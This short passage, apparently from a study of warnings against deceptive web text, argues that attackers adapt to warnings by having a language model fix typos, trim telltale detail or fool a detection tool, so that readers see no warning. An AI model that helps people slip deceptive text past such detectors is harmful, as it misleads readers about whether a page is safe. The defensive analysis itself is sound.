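Attackers would respond differently to different warnings. If a warning tells people to look for typos, attackers can have a language model correct the text. Readers in the deception experiment weren't warned about added detail, but such a warning would lead liars to ask the model for less of it. If the warning comes from a detector, the attacker only has to fool the detector. The visitor then sees no warning and may take that as a sign that the page is safe.
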